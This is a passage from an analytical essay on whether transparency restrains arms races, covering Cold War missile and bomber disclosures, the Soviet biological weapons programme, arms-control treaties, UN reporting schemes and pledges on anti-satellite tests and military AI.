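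Khrushchev had good reasons to say so. The United States published maps and budgets, and Soviet diplomats could learn a great deal from American newspapers. American officials knew much less about the Soviet Union, so they would have learned much more from aerial photographs of both countries. Suppose each side had 100 important military sites, and the Soviet Union already knew where 80 of the American ones were, while the United States knew only 20 of the Soviet ones. If the photographs revealed everything, the Soviet Union would learn about 20 more sites and the United States about 80 more.

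The photographs would also have given American bombers better targeting information and revealed how weak the Soviet bomber force was, which Soviet leaders were trying to hide. At an air show that summer, they apparently flew the same few bombers past foreign observers several times to make the fleet look larger. Accurate information might have calmed the Americans, but it would also have removed the uncertainty about Soviet strength that Khrushchev relied on to deter them.

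Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies offer of mutual aerial inspection was weak evidence of good intentions, since he later said he had known the Soviet Union would refuse. He had also approved the U-2 spy plane in November 1954, and it began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The United States thus obtained many of the photographs that Open Skies would have provided without giving any in return. American leaders learned a great deal from the flights but could not use them to reassure the public, because the government kept them secret until the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

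NATO countries and former members of the Soviet bloc signed an Open Skies treaty in 1992. By then satellites had photographed most of what an aircraft could see, so Russia had much less secrecy to lose, and its government wanted better relations with the West. The treaty still depended on politics. The United States left in 2020, accusing Russia of violations, and Russia left the following year.

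### Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957–61

The Soviet Union publicly disclosed a new capability on 4 October 1957 by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It gained prestige and gave away little, because it had already announced a successful long-range missile test in August. The United States spent heavily in response, and within a year it had created the space agency NASA, increased funding for science education and sped up its missile programmes.

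Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a close race that publicity made worse. They write that the launch of Sputnik made Eisenhower give new priority to Vanguard, the delayed American satellite project. Vanguard's rocket exploded in December on its first attempt to launch a satellite. An army team using a different rocket put up the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958. The team could probably have done so earlier, so the two countries were closer than Sputnik made them look.

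Eisenhower was also calmer than this account implies, because he had secret evidence that the United States was not in military danger. Much of the pressure came from Congress, the newspapers and the armed forces, which could use Sputnik to demand more money. A disclosure can therefore speed up a race without changing the leader's estimate of the rival. The case is good evidence that a public success can increase spending, but it does not show that the United States became more reckless.

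The missile gap began with a false disclosure. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were making missiles like sausages, and the U.S. Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4. Soviet secrecy made the bluff hard to expose, because no American could visit the factories and the U-2 covered only part of the country. Eisenhower suspected the truth but could not prove it in public without revealing the U-2 flights. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 election.

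Emery-Xu and colleagues also claim that the Soviet Union built missiles slowly because its leaders knew they were ahead. This is doubtful, because the Soviets led in launching satellites but not in missiles ready for war. Their first long-range missile took hours to prepare and needed huge, vulnerable launch sites, so Soviet leaders preferred to wait for a better one.

False estimates of Soviet missile strength explain only part of the American build-up. By September 1961, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead, yet it went on to deploy more than 1,000 long-range missiles by 1967. American officials wanted a large lead partly because the Air Force and Congress pressed for one. Better information would have removed the reason for panic, but officials would probably still have wanted to stay ahead.

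In October 1961 the Kennedy administration made its strength public through a speech by Roswell Gilpatric, a senior defence official. Khrushchev learned from it that the Americans had seen through his bluff. A year later he secretly put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, which offered a quick way to threaten more American cities. He also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, and historians disagree about which motive mattered more. The episode is at least consistent with the idea that a state may take a dangerous shortcut after its rival reveals that it is behind.

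South Africa's secret bombs are a weaker example than Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest. Their August 2023 draft calls the first bomb thermonuclear, meaning that it used nuclear fusion, but all six were much simpler fission devices. The country's neighbours also had no realistic means of building their own, so secrecy is not needed to explain why no race followed.

### American warhead figures and China's silence

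In May 2010 the United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile, which it had kept secret for decades. It also released the figures for past years, including a peak of 31,255 warheads in 1967.

| Date of count | Warheads in the American stockpile |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | 5,113 |
| September 2017 | 3,822 |
| September 2020 | 3,750 |
| September 2023 | 3,748 |

The disclosure revealed little, because independent researchers had already estimated the total almost exactly, and the figures omitted the warheads' locations and excluded retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The US government announced the first figure at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was trying to impress countries without nuclear weapons at least as much as its rivals. Britain, an ally, announced a ceiling for its whole stockpile within weeks. The United States stopped publishing the figures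 during President Trump's first term and resumed in 2021, the year Britain began disclosing less about its own numbers.

China has never published a comparable figure. Its officials say that intentions matter more than numbers, and that China disclosed its intentions in 1964 when it promised never to use nuclear weapons first. They also argue that secrecy protects a small arsenal from attack. Publishing even a total can weaken that protection. Suppose an attacker had found 180 Chinese warheads and could destroy them all. If it knew that China had 200, it would expect only 20 to survive. If it thought China might have 300, it would have to allow for as many as 120 surviving and be much more careful. The United States can publish its total more safely because it has thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines.

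This argument becomes less convincing as China's arsenal grows. The American defence department put China's warhead count in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by mid-2024. China may still fear for its survival, and Perkovich, in *No Losers*, thinks it is expanding its arsenal partly to protect its missiles from American nuclear, conventional and possibly cyber attack. But China's secrecy about its plans encourages American officials to prepare for a larger force than China may intend to build. Each side can then use the other's preparations to justify its own.

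The American figures did not cause China's expansion, which has more to do with American weapons and missile defences. Washington also offered little in return for Chinese openness. According to Perkovich, recent administrations urged China to join arms talks on terms that they knew it would refuse but that helped them win money from Congress for new weapons. He suggests testing China's intentions with a more attractive offer, such as limits on both American missile defences and Chinese missiles. As with Open Skies, a rival's refusal of one-sided terms is weak evidence of how it would respond to better ones.

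### The end of New START

Russia and the United States were much more open with each other than either was with China, until a war interrupted that openness. Their New START treaty, in force from 2011, limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also provided for data exchanges twice a year and up to 18 inspections, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*. The exchanges and inspections gave each side information that satellites could not, such as how many warheads a given missile carried.

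In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty because of American support for Ukraine. It stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States did the same in return. The two countries had built this transparency over decades, but Russia could end it within weeks over a dispute unrelated to missile numbers.

The limits seem to have outlasted the inspections, whose loss did not immediately lead to a build-up. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes American assessments that found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number in 2024. Russia may have held back because it was spending heavily on the war or because it did not want the United States to add warheads too.

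New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply before the deadline. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) records that on the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", but it found no active negotiations at the time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking, but says both seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

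Both countries could add warheads fairly quickly, because many of their missiles carry fewer than they have room for. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if the countries filled this space, but considers this highly unlikely. Without data exchanges, each government will find it harder to tell whether the other has started adding warheads. Governments can still count silos and bombers by satellite, and one proposal would have countries cooperate, without inspectors, to make their weapons easier to see from space.

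On the day the treaty expired, China said it would not join nuclear disarmament talks for the time being because its forces were far below the American or Russian level. In 2024, it had suspended nuclear stability talks with the United States in response to arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions.

### What would have had to change

Better information would probably have helped most in 1909 and during the missile gap. In both cases a government overestimated its rival's weapons, and inspectors in a few shipyards or missile factories could have corrected the mistake. Openness could have made these races cheaper without ending them, because Britain would still have insisted on a larger fleet than Germany's, and the United States on a larger missile force than the Soviet Union's.

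The Baruch Plan and Open Skies needed different terms because each would have required the Soviet Union, the weaker and more secretive state, to give up its main protection while the United States kept an advantage. The United States could have offered something of comparable value at the same time, such as a halt to bomb production in 1946, though that might still not have satisfied Stalin. China's position is similar in one respect, because it would have more reason to reveal the size of its arsenal if it were confident that its weapons could survive an attack.

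Germany wanted a fleet that could challenge Britain, and Britain would not tolerate one. Exchanging facts could not have settled the naval race unless one side changed its aims.

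## Biological weapons and the treaty that one side secretly broke

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without requiring any rival to do the same. Less than three years later the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. It then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for about twenty years.

### What Nixon gave up

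Nixon acted after a government study of more than six months. He warned that biological weapons could start global epidemics and that nobody could be sure of controlling them. American officials also thought the weapons had little military use, and the United States still had its nuclear arsenal. According to the State Department's official history, the announcement was also meant to prepare the way for the Senate to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids using chemical and biological weapons in war.

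Britain had proposed a treaty banning biological weapons, and only Canada had supported it. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon added American support and said he hoped other nations would follow.

Over the next three years the United States destroyed its biological weapons in front of American and foreign reporters and began converting its laboratories to civilian work. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four through buildings that were to become cancer laboratories. Zilinskas (2016) recounts in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the buildings much as the army had left them. Petrovsky complained about the "superficiality" of the visit.

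Nixon's renunciation was weak evidence of peaceful intent, because a hostile state with nuclear weapons could also give up germ weapons it considered useless. Destroying the stocks was more persuasive than announcing the renunciation, but the reporters who watched could not confirm that the United States had no other stocks.

### A treaty without inspectors

Diplomats had always negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union opposed Britain's plan to separate them until 1971. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site verification.

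Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons, but lets them keep germs for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines. Possessing anthrax bacteria is therefore not in itself a violation. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

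If Britain and the United States had insisted on inspections, they would probably have got no treaty, because the Soviet Union did not accept inspectors at its military exercises until 1986. But without inspections, the Soviet Union could sign whether or not it meant to comply.

### What the Soviet Union built

Soviet leaders decided to expand their programme before they signed the convention. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, and Leitenberg places it at the end of 1971. The treaty therefore can't have provoked the expansion, but it didn't stop it either.

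A secret 1971 order called for a new organisation, Biopreparat, disguised as a civilian body. Its scientists used genetic engineering to try to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or more resistant to treatment. Biopreparat and three ministries ran 40 to 50 research and production sites. A review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) puts the total staff at 65,000. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

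By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them. But its stocks still consisted of ordinary strains, and its aircraft could not have carried them to the United States, apart from Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that Europe and China would have been the targets.

The Soviet Union had learned partly from American publications that biological weapons were worth having and how to build them. Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American programme during the Second World War, later wrote about what such weapons could do. Some former Soviet weapons scientists said his work was the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s. The American defence department also published technical details of its germ bomblets in 1962 and 1972, and the Soviet Union apparently copied them.

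In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages, causing an epidemic. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but the convention gave them no right to send inspectors. The Soviet Union moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

The secret began to come out in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains Soviet memos that show how officials reacted. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested exchanging some information with the United States. The defence minister objected that this would contradict all earlier Soviet claims that the country had never had biological weapons, and the foreign ministry backed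 down the next day.

American and British leaders and officials raised the matter as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. Leitenberg says Soviet documents prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme while he denied it. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear and finds that officials lied to him as well as to the world. In 1992, under American pressure, Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March of that year.

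### Why the Soviet Union did not follow

Scholars have had to reconstruct the Soviet decision from indirect evidence because the documents are still secret. Most of what they know comes from Biopreparat's scientists and managers, who were not senior enough to know how the leadership decided.

The best-supported explanation is bureaucratic interest. In the late 1960s the Soviet military was considering closing the programme. Nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary, and it was producing little, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories. Zilinskas thinks Nixon's announcement may have strengthened the officials who wanted to close it.

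Two men worked to save the programme. General Yefim Smirnov ran it and believed in it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted money for modern biology and apparently found that he could get it by promising weapons. He supposedly said that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

That quotation may be apocryphal, and Pasechnik knew of Ovchinnikov's main memorandum to the party leadership only from friends. Scientists may also overestimate how much another scientist mattered. But nearly all the scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the expansion, and his interests explain why the new programme relied on genetic engineering.

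The evidence that Soviet leaders disbelieved Nixon is weaker. In mandatory briefings, the KGB, the Soviet security service, told workers in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing biological weapons. These briefings show only what the government told its staff, some of whom found them crude. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew the claim was false, and their agencies never found a site where such an American programme could have been operating. Petrovsky's unsatisfactory tour cannot have caused the decision, because it happened later.

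The American diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff also found an archive reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American chemical and biological programme. Soviet leaders were therefore already planning to compete before Nixon renounced biological weapons. Still, doubt about the renunciation was useful to Smirnov. He probably told sceptical generals that the United States had moved its weapons work into universities and private companies, and they had no way to prove him wrong.

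American agencies may have strengthened his case. From 1965 the FBI and the U.S. Army fed false information about American chemical and biological research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they also used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The National Security Council, which advises the president, and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, an article on the affair, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been too clever.

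Nobody has shown that the deception changed Soviet policy. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas saying the deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports more cautiously that they suggest it reinforced what Soviet leaders already believed. By 2014, after interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty.

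He also notes that the Central Committee papers available to him never mention it. But those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so they are poor evidence about a decision made around 1971. The false messages did arrive while Soviet leaders were deciding what to do, but no document or witness connects the messages to the decision.

Even if the Soviet government had believed Nixon, it would have had a reason to cheat. Zilinskas thinks its generals wanted weapons that their enemies did not know about and could not defend against, for use after a nuclear exchange with the United States or in a war with China. Such weapons would have been more valuable if the United States really had disarmed. He says another reason for the decision was the good chance of keeping the programme secret. If he is right, the Soviet Union was in a prisoner's dilemma, and perhaps only a real risk of detection would have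 restrained it.

If nobody can check a country's renunciation, a rival may therefore sign a treaty without changing what it believes or does. Nixon's announcement helped produce a treaty that most governments wanted, but it gave Soviet officials who favoured restraint no proof they could use to argue against Smirnov.

### Visits without rules

British and American experts first visited Soviet biological sites in January 1991, after long negotiations, and left more suspicious than when they arrived. In September 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States tried a more formal arrangement. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Russia agreed to open its non-military biological sites to visits at any time. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up working groups to consider mutual visits. Visitors would have unlimited access and could take samples and interview staff,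 provided they respected "confidential information".

The visits to non-military sites went ahead, although the British government gave Parliament inconsistent accounts of them. One minister said that experts had visited five sites, beginning in November 1992 (Hansard, 1994), while another said they had visited four, beginning in October 1993 (Hansard, 1999). The talks about military sites ended in 1996 without agreement. The defence ministry's three main laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014.

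The arrangement gave visitors the easiest access to the sites that worried them least and postponed the hardest questions, including what Russia could withhold as confidential. Under the INF missile treaty, by contrast, the two sides had agreed in advance what inspectors could measure at the factory gate, so each knew what it would reveal and what counted as a refusal. Without such rules, a host can defend any limit on access as reasonable while the visitor treats it as suspicious. The Soviet officials who toured the American laboratories in 1972 had also been free to dismiss what they saw.

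Better rules might not have opened the Russian military laboratories. According to Leitenberg, the officers who had run the Soviet programme kept their jobs despite Yeltsin's promise to dismiss them, and Yeltsin lost interest. Russian negotiators may have failed to agree on rules because they did not want any visitors. Foreign governments had more success where they offered money. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites to civilian work, which gave outsiders enough access to confirm that the work there was legitimate.

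### Whether the treaty was still worth having

Supporters of the convention can reply that most countries have joined it and kept to it. Even the Soviet Union behaved as though the ban mattered. It kept its biological programme more secret than its nuclear one, and so could not use it to deter anyone. When Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States could accuse the Soviet Union of breaking a public promise. Without the treaty, they could have objected only to a weapons programme much like the one the United States had run until 1969.

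Russia still claims to respect the ban. Under Vladimir Putin it has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and says the Soviet programme was purely defensive. In 2022 it used the convention's procedures to accuse Ukraine and the United States of violations. *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) records that the states at the resulting meeting could not agree whether the accusations had merit. The convention sets a shared standard, but without inspections governments have no reliable way to determine who has broken it.

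It is hard to say how much the treaty has restrained other countries, because many had no use for biological weapons and might never have built them. By the end of the 1980s, at least half a dozen countries had decided to develop them despite the treaty. The treaty may also have left honest countries more exposed, because some people in Britain and the United States thought it allowed their governments to spend much less on biological defence. If a state cuts its defences because it trusts an unverified ban, cheating becomes more rewarding.

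Members of the convention now also make annual declarations, but the convention still has no inspectors. Dando and Whitby (2025) think an effective system would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those in the chemical weapons treaty, and they think rapid change is unlikely.

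## Reporting schemes and public pledges across many states

In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to report to one another each year on subjects such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union submitted reports in the scheme's early years while still running a secret biological weapons programme. A state can therefore join a transparency scheme without changing its conduct, and most records covering many states show only which ones have joined.

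### Who sends in reports

Seventeen states submitted confidence-building reports under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) in 1987, and a record 113, about 60 per cent of members, did so in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Championing disarmament* (2025). Shearer, Potter and colleagues note in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures* that the share had never passed half before 2021.

Practical help probably explains much of the recent growth in returns. In a United Nations (2025) transcript, the head of the convention's support unit told delegates that his staff had run 55 training events on the returns since 2022. The number of members that had never sent a return fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in August 2025. The training is useful, but it does not show that rivals prompt one another to open up.

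Few of the officials who compile these returns regularly read those of other states. Of about 60 who answered questions at a workshop in late 2024, 29 per cent never looked at other states' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did, and 7 per cent did so regularly. Intelligence agencies may read them more diligently. But about 65 per cent of the 2025 returns were open only to other members, so independent researchers could not examine them. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) reports broad agreement that the returns in any case contain too little information to judge whether a state is complying.

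Governments have struggled to improve the scheme because they decide by consensus. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the convention's annual meeting in December 2025 had three days available but ended on the first, after members failed to agree on a programme of work. In August 2026 Russia was still pressing its proposal that states declare their military laboratories abroad, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). After Russia's accusations over Ukraine, a new form could reassure rivals or lead to further disputes.

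The United Nations has also asked governments to report their military spending since 1980. Its *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) contains reports from 62 governments. The 2002 edition had 68, the 2012 edition 30 and the 2019 edition 28. These totals leave out late reports, so small changes from year to year mean little.

Governments can choose how much to reveal. The fullest form has separate lines for aircraft, ships and nuclear warheads, but Australia entered all 14 billion Australian dollars of its 2024 procurement under "other". Israel gave a single figure for everything. Eight governments filed nil reports, which are meant for states that spend nothing on armed forces. They included Andorra and Iceland, but also Kuwait, which has an army, a navy and an air force.

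The third scheme is the UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly set up in 1991, after the Gulf War. States are asked to report their imports and exports of seven kinds of major weapon, and now also of small arms. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, counts 175 states that have reported at least once, but far fewer do so every year. As of late August 2026, the Register had received 72 reports for 2025, according to slides by the ATT Secretariat (2026), which serves the separate Arms Trade Treaty. In the early 2000s, it received more than 110 a year.

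| Scheme | Earlier participation | Latest full count | Share of eligible states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological returns | 17 in 1987 | 113 in 2024 | About 60% |
| Military spending reports | 68 in 2002, 28 in 2019 | 62 in 2025 | 32% |
| Register of Conventional Arms | More than 110 a year in the early 2000s | 72 for 2025 | 37% |

An advisory board of the UN Secretary-General thinks states drift away from stand-alone reporting schemes. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) contrasts the uneven record of the spending reports with the Register, which has benefited from its links to the Arms Trade Treaty. Treaty members can have their required treaty reports forwarded to the Register. The treaty's secretariat forwarded 39 per cent of the reports for 2021 and 59 per cent of those for 2025.

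Even a treaty obligation does not guarantee that governments will report. Members submitted 87 per cent of the reports due under the Arms Trade Treaty for 2015 and 69 per cent of those for 2024. Governments face few consequences for missing a deadline, even when it is legally binding.

### Whether rivals report, and whether anyone armed less

Of the five countries that spend the most on their armed forces (the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India), only Germany appears in the 2025 compilation of spending reports. Britain is also missing. More than half of the 62 governments that did report are European, and most of those belong to the same alliance, so they were mainly informing their allies.

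The largest arms exporters report to the Register more consistently, but their reports reveal little that would otherwise stay secret, because a buyer can report the same sale and a shipment of tanks is hard to hide. Information about weapons that a state makes for its own forces is optional background in the Register. The United States, Russia and China make most of their own weapons, so each can build up its forces without having to report much.

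China stopped reporting to the Register in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. It did not resume until 2007. The sales were not secret, so China was objecting to the political meaning of the entry.

There is little sign that reporting has restrained any country's military spending. SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military budgets, estimates that world military spending rose by 2.9 per cent in 2025 to $2,887 billion, the eleventh annual rise in a row. Participation in the UN spending reports more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, while spending kept growing. American spending fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025, but the United States had not reported that year. Chinese spending rose by 7.4 per cent and Russian spending by 5.9 per cent.

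In Europe, where most of the reporting governments are, military spending rose by 14 per cent, according to SIPRI's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). Russia's war against Ukraine is the obvious reason. There is no evidence that European governments would have armed even faster if they had known less about one another, though it is possible. They were responding to Russia, which they had much stronger reasons to fear than its missing report.

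### Why early joiners look so well behaved

Comparing states inside a scheme with states outside it can make the scheme look far more effective than it is. Suppose 60 of 100 states are careful and break some rule 5 per cent of the time, while the other 40 are careless and break it 50 per cent of the time. A new pledge attracts 54 of the careful states and 4 of the careless ones. Members will then break the rule about 8 per cent of the time and non-members about 44 per cent of the time, even if the pledge has changed no state's conduct.

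The selection problem arises because states that already comply join first, since they have to change almost nothing to do so. One study had found that countries which formally accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments were more likely to follow it. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein concluded that much of this difference came from which countries accepted the rule in the first place.

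Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same state before and after it joins, or by studying a scheme that states do not choose to enter. Rankings suit the second approach because their compilers usually decide which states to include.

### What rankings have changed

Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the U.S. State Department's annual report on human trafficking in *Politics by Number* (2015). Since 2001 the department has sorted countries into tiers by how well they fight trafficking, and it later added a watch list for countries at risk of demotion. Kelley and Simmons found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and even more likely to do so if they were on the watch list.

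They attribute this to social pressure, meaning that governments care how they compare with others. But the United States can also withhold some kinds of aid from countries in the lowest tier, so fear of losing money may explain part of the response. And the study measured whether governments passed laws, which is easier than catching traffickers.

In *A Race to the Top?* (2019), Dan Honig and Catherine Weaver studied the Aid Transparency Index, which ranks foreign aid donors by how much they publish about their spending and projects. Publish What You Fund, a small British charity, compiles the index and has no power to punish donors. Honig and Weaver compared donors' openness before and after the index began to cover them, using data from 2006 to 2013, and conducted more than 150 interviews to find out why some donors had changed.

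They found that the index influenced donors, including powerful ones, though not all equally. It worked mainly through the officials who ran the agencies, who compared their scores with those of their peers, learned from the index how to publish better data, and came to see openness as part of doing the job well. Pressure from voters mattered less. Donor governments also promised in 2011 to publish their aid data in a common format, so some agencies would have improved without the index, but the interviews show that officials paid attention to the index itself.

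This is the best evidence that a public comparison can start something like a race to the top, and it comes from organisations that do not threaten one another. A Swedish official who publishes a list of wells in Tanzania does not make Sweden easier to attack. Aid officials tend to believe that openness improves their work, and they depend on parliaments and partner governments that want to see where the money goes. Outsiders can also check the score by looking for the data on the website.

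Military officers are more likely to learn that secrecy protects their soldiers, and their colleagues may admire them for keeping secrets. A low score for openness might even please an army that wants its enemies to overestimate it. A small charity also can't easily find out what an armed force has left out. Reputation could still affect the parts of military conduct that outsiders can see and allies care about, such as corruption in procurement, but it is much less likely to persuade armed forces to disclose information that would help an enemy.

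Once governments care about a ranking, people also have a reason to manipulate it. The World Bank's *Doing Business* index compared how easily companies could operate in different countries, and many governments changed their rules to improve their rank. The bank ended the index in 2021 after investigators found that staff had altered data affecting China, Saudi Arabia and other countries. If governments will pressure economists over a business index, they have more reason to pressure whoever ranks their weapons programmes.

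### Reporting under the Paris Agreement

Climate policy is a harder test than aid, since cutting emissions costs money and each country gains when others do the cutting. The Paris Agreement lets governments choose their own targets, then requires most of them to report on their progress every two years. Experts review the reports but are not allowed to judge whether a country's target is ambitious enough. The agreement requires the process to be "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive".

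In a review of these rules, Romain Weikmans, Harro van Asselt and Timmons Roberts (2020) doubted that reporting would do much to make countries raise their targets. Targets take so many forms that governments and campaigners have trouble comparing them, and no official body has the job of shaming countries that lag behind. The students in the pledge-and-review experiment could see and grade every contribution in the same currency, yet they barely gave more.

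The first reports under the new rules were due only at the end of 2024, so it is too early to tell clearly how the rules have affected emissions. Early signs of compliance are poor. Only about 13 of the 195 parties met the February 2025 deadline for announcing new targets. The United States did not submit its usual emissions inventory that April, and it left the agreement in January 2026. Many governments say that preparing reports has taught them where their own emissions come from, but this benefit does not depend on other countries reading the reports.

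### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

On 18 April 2022, Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from the ground, and invited other countries to make the same promise. Five months earlier, Russia had blown up one of its own old satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Such debris can destroy any country's spacecraft, including those of the country that created it.

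Canada made the same pledge within a month, and 37 states had made it by the end of 2023, many of them through a joint European Union statement. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to make the pledge. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile: the United States, Russia, China and India. Of these, only the United States has taken the pledge against such tests. The other 36 countries that took it had never conducted one, which makes this an almost pure case of the selection problem. Their promises may still be useful, because a country such as France or Japan might one day want such a weapon, and testing it would now be embarrassing.

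Russia and China objected that the pledge did not restrict the weapons themselves. A state could still build anti-satellite missiles and test them by aiming at an empty point in space. The United States had also destroyed a satellite in 2008, so it was asking others to stop such tests after learning what it needed from its own. Russia and China prefer their own draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which American governments have rejected, partly because it does not restrict missiles on the ground and has no adequate means of verification. Each side has therefore proposed limits on the activities it is most willing to give up.

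The American pledge required little sacrifice, much like Kennedy's promise on atmospheric tests. The United States relies on satellites more than any rival does, so it had the most to lose from debris, and it kept missile-defence interceptors that can reach low orbits. A hostile state with as many satellites might have made the same promise. But unlike most declarations, the pledge can be verified by others, because radars in several countries would detect the debris from a destructive test.

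No country is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after Harris spoke. That is weak evidence of success because these tests are rare, with four in the fifteen years from 2007 to 2021. If countries had gone on testing at that rate, the chance of three years without a test would still have been about 45 per cent.

In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied this. That April it vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. The American pledge may have made debris-producing tests less acceptable, but it did not persuade Russia to stop competing in space.

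A later American president could drop the pledge without anyone's approval, since it is only a policy statement. The second Trump administration apparently had not done so by the end of 2025. As long as Russia and China have not joined the pledge, an American general who wants to resume testing can argue that restraint has produced no commitment from the countries that matter.

### Pledges on military AI

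In February 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which asks states to review the legality of their systems, train the people who use them, test the systems for their intended uses and keep the ability to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These measures are mostly safeguards, and the declaration also asks states to publish suitable information about how they carry them out.

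By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies or partners, but Russia and China had not. The first version also asked states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 left this out. The omission may have made it easier for states to sign, but it weakened their commitments on one of the issues where rivals most need reassurance.

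The selection problem is at its worst here because outsiders cannot observe compliance, so they cannot tell a state that endorses the declaration and carries on as before from one that has improved. Radar can detect the fragments of a satellite, but nobody abroad can see whether an army trained its officers to distrust a targeting program. The Pentagon had already adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and had rules on autonomous weapons before that, so the United States was largely asking other states to adopt American practice.

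A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month. China and the United States both endorsed its first, very general call to action. Russia was not invited. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states, including the United States but not China, supported a more detailed blueprint.

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries there signed its declaration of 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. Several attendees blamed tension between the United States and its European allies. The fall from 61 to 35 does not prove that governments have become less careful, because the texts differed. But the United States, which had led the effort on public pledges, was no longer willing to sign the next one, although it apparently had not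 withdrawn from its own declaration.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China moved fast. If he is right, more signatures from friendly states will not help much unless Russia and China accept limits that others can check.

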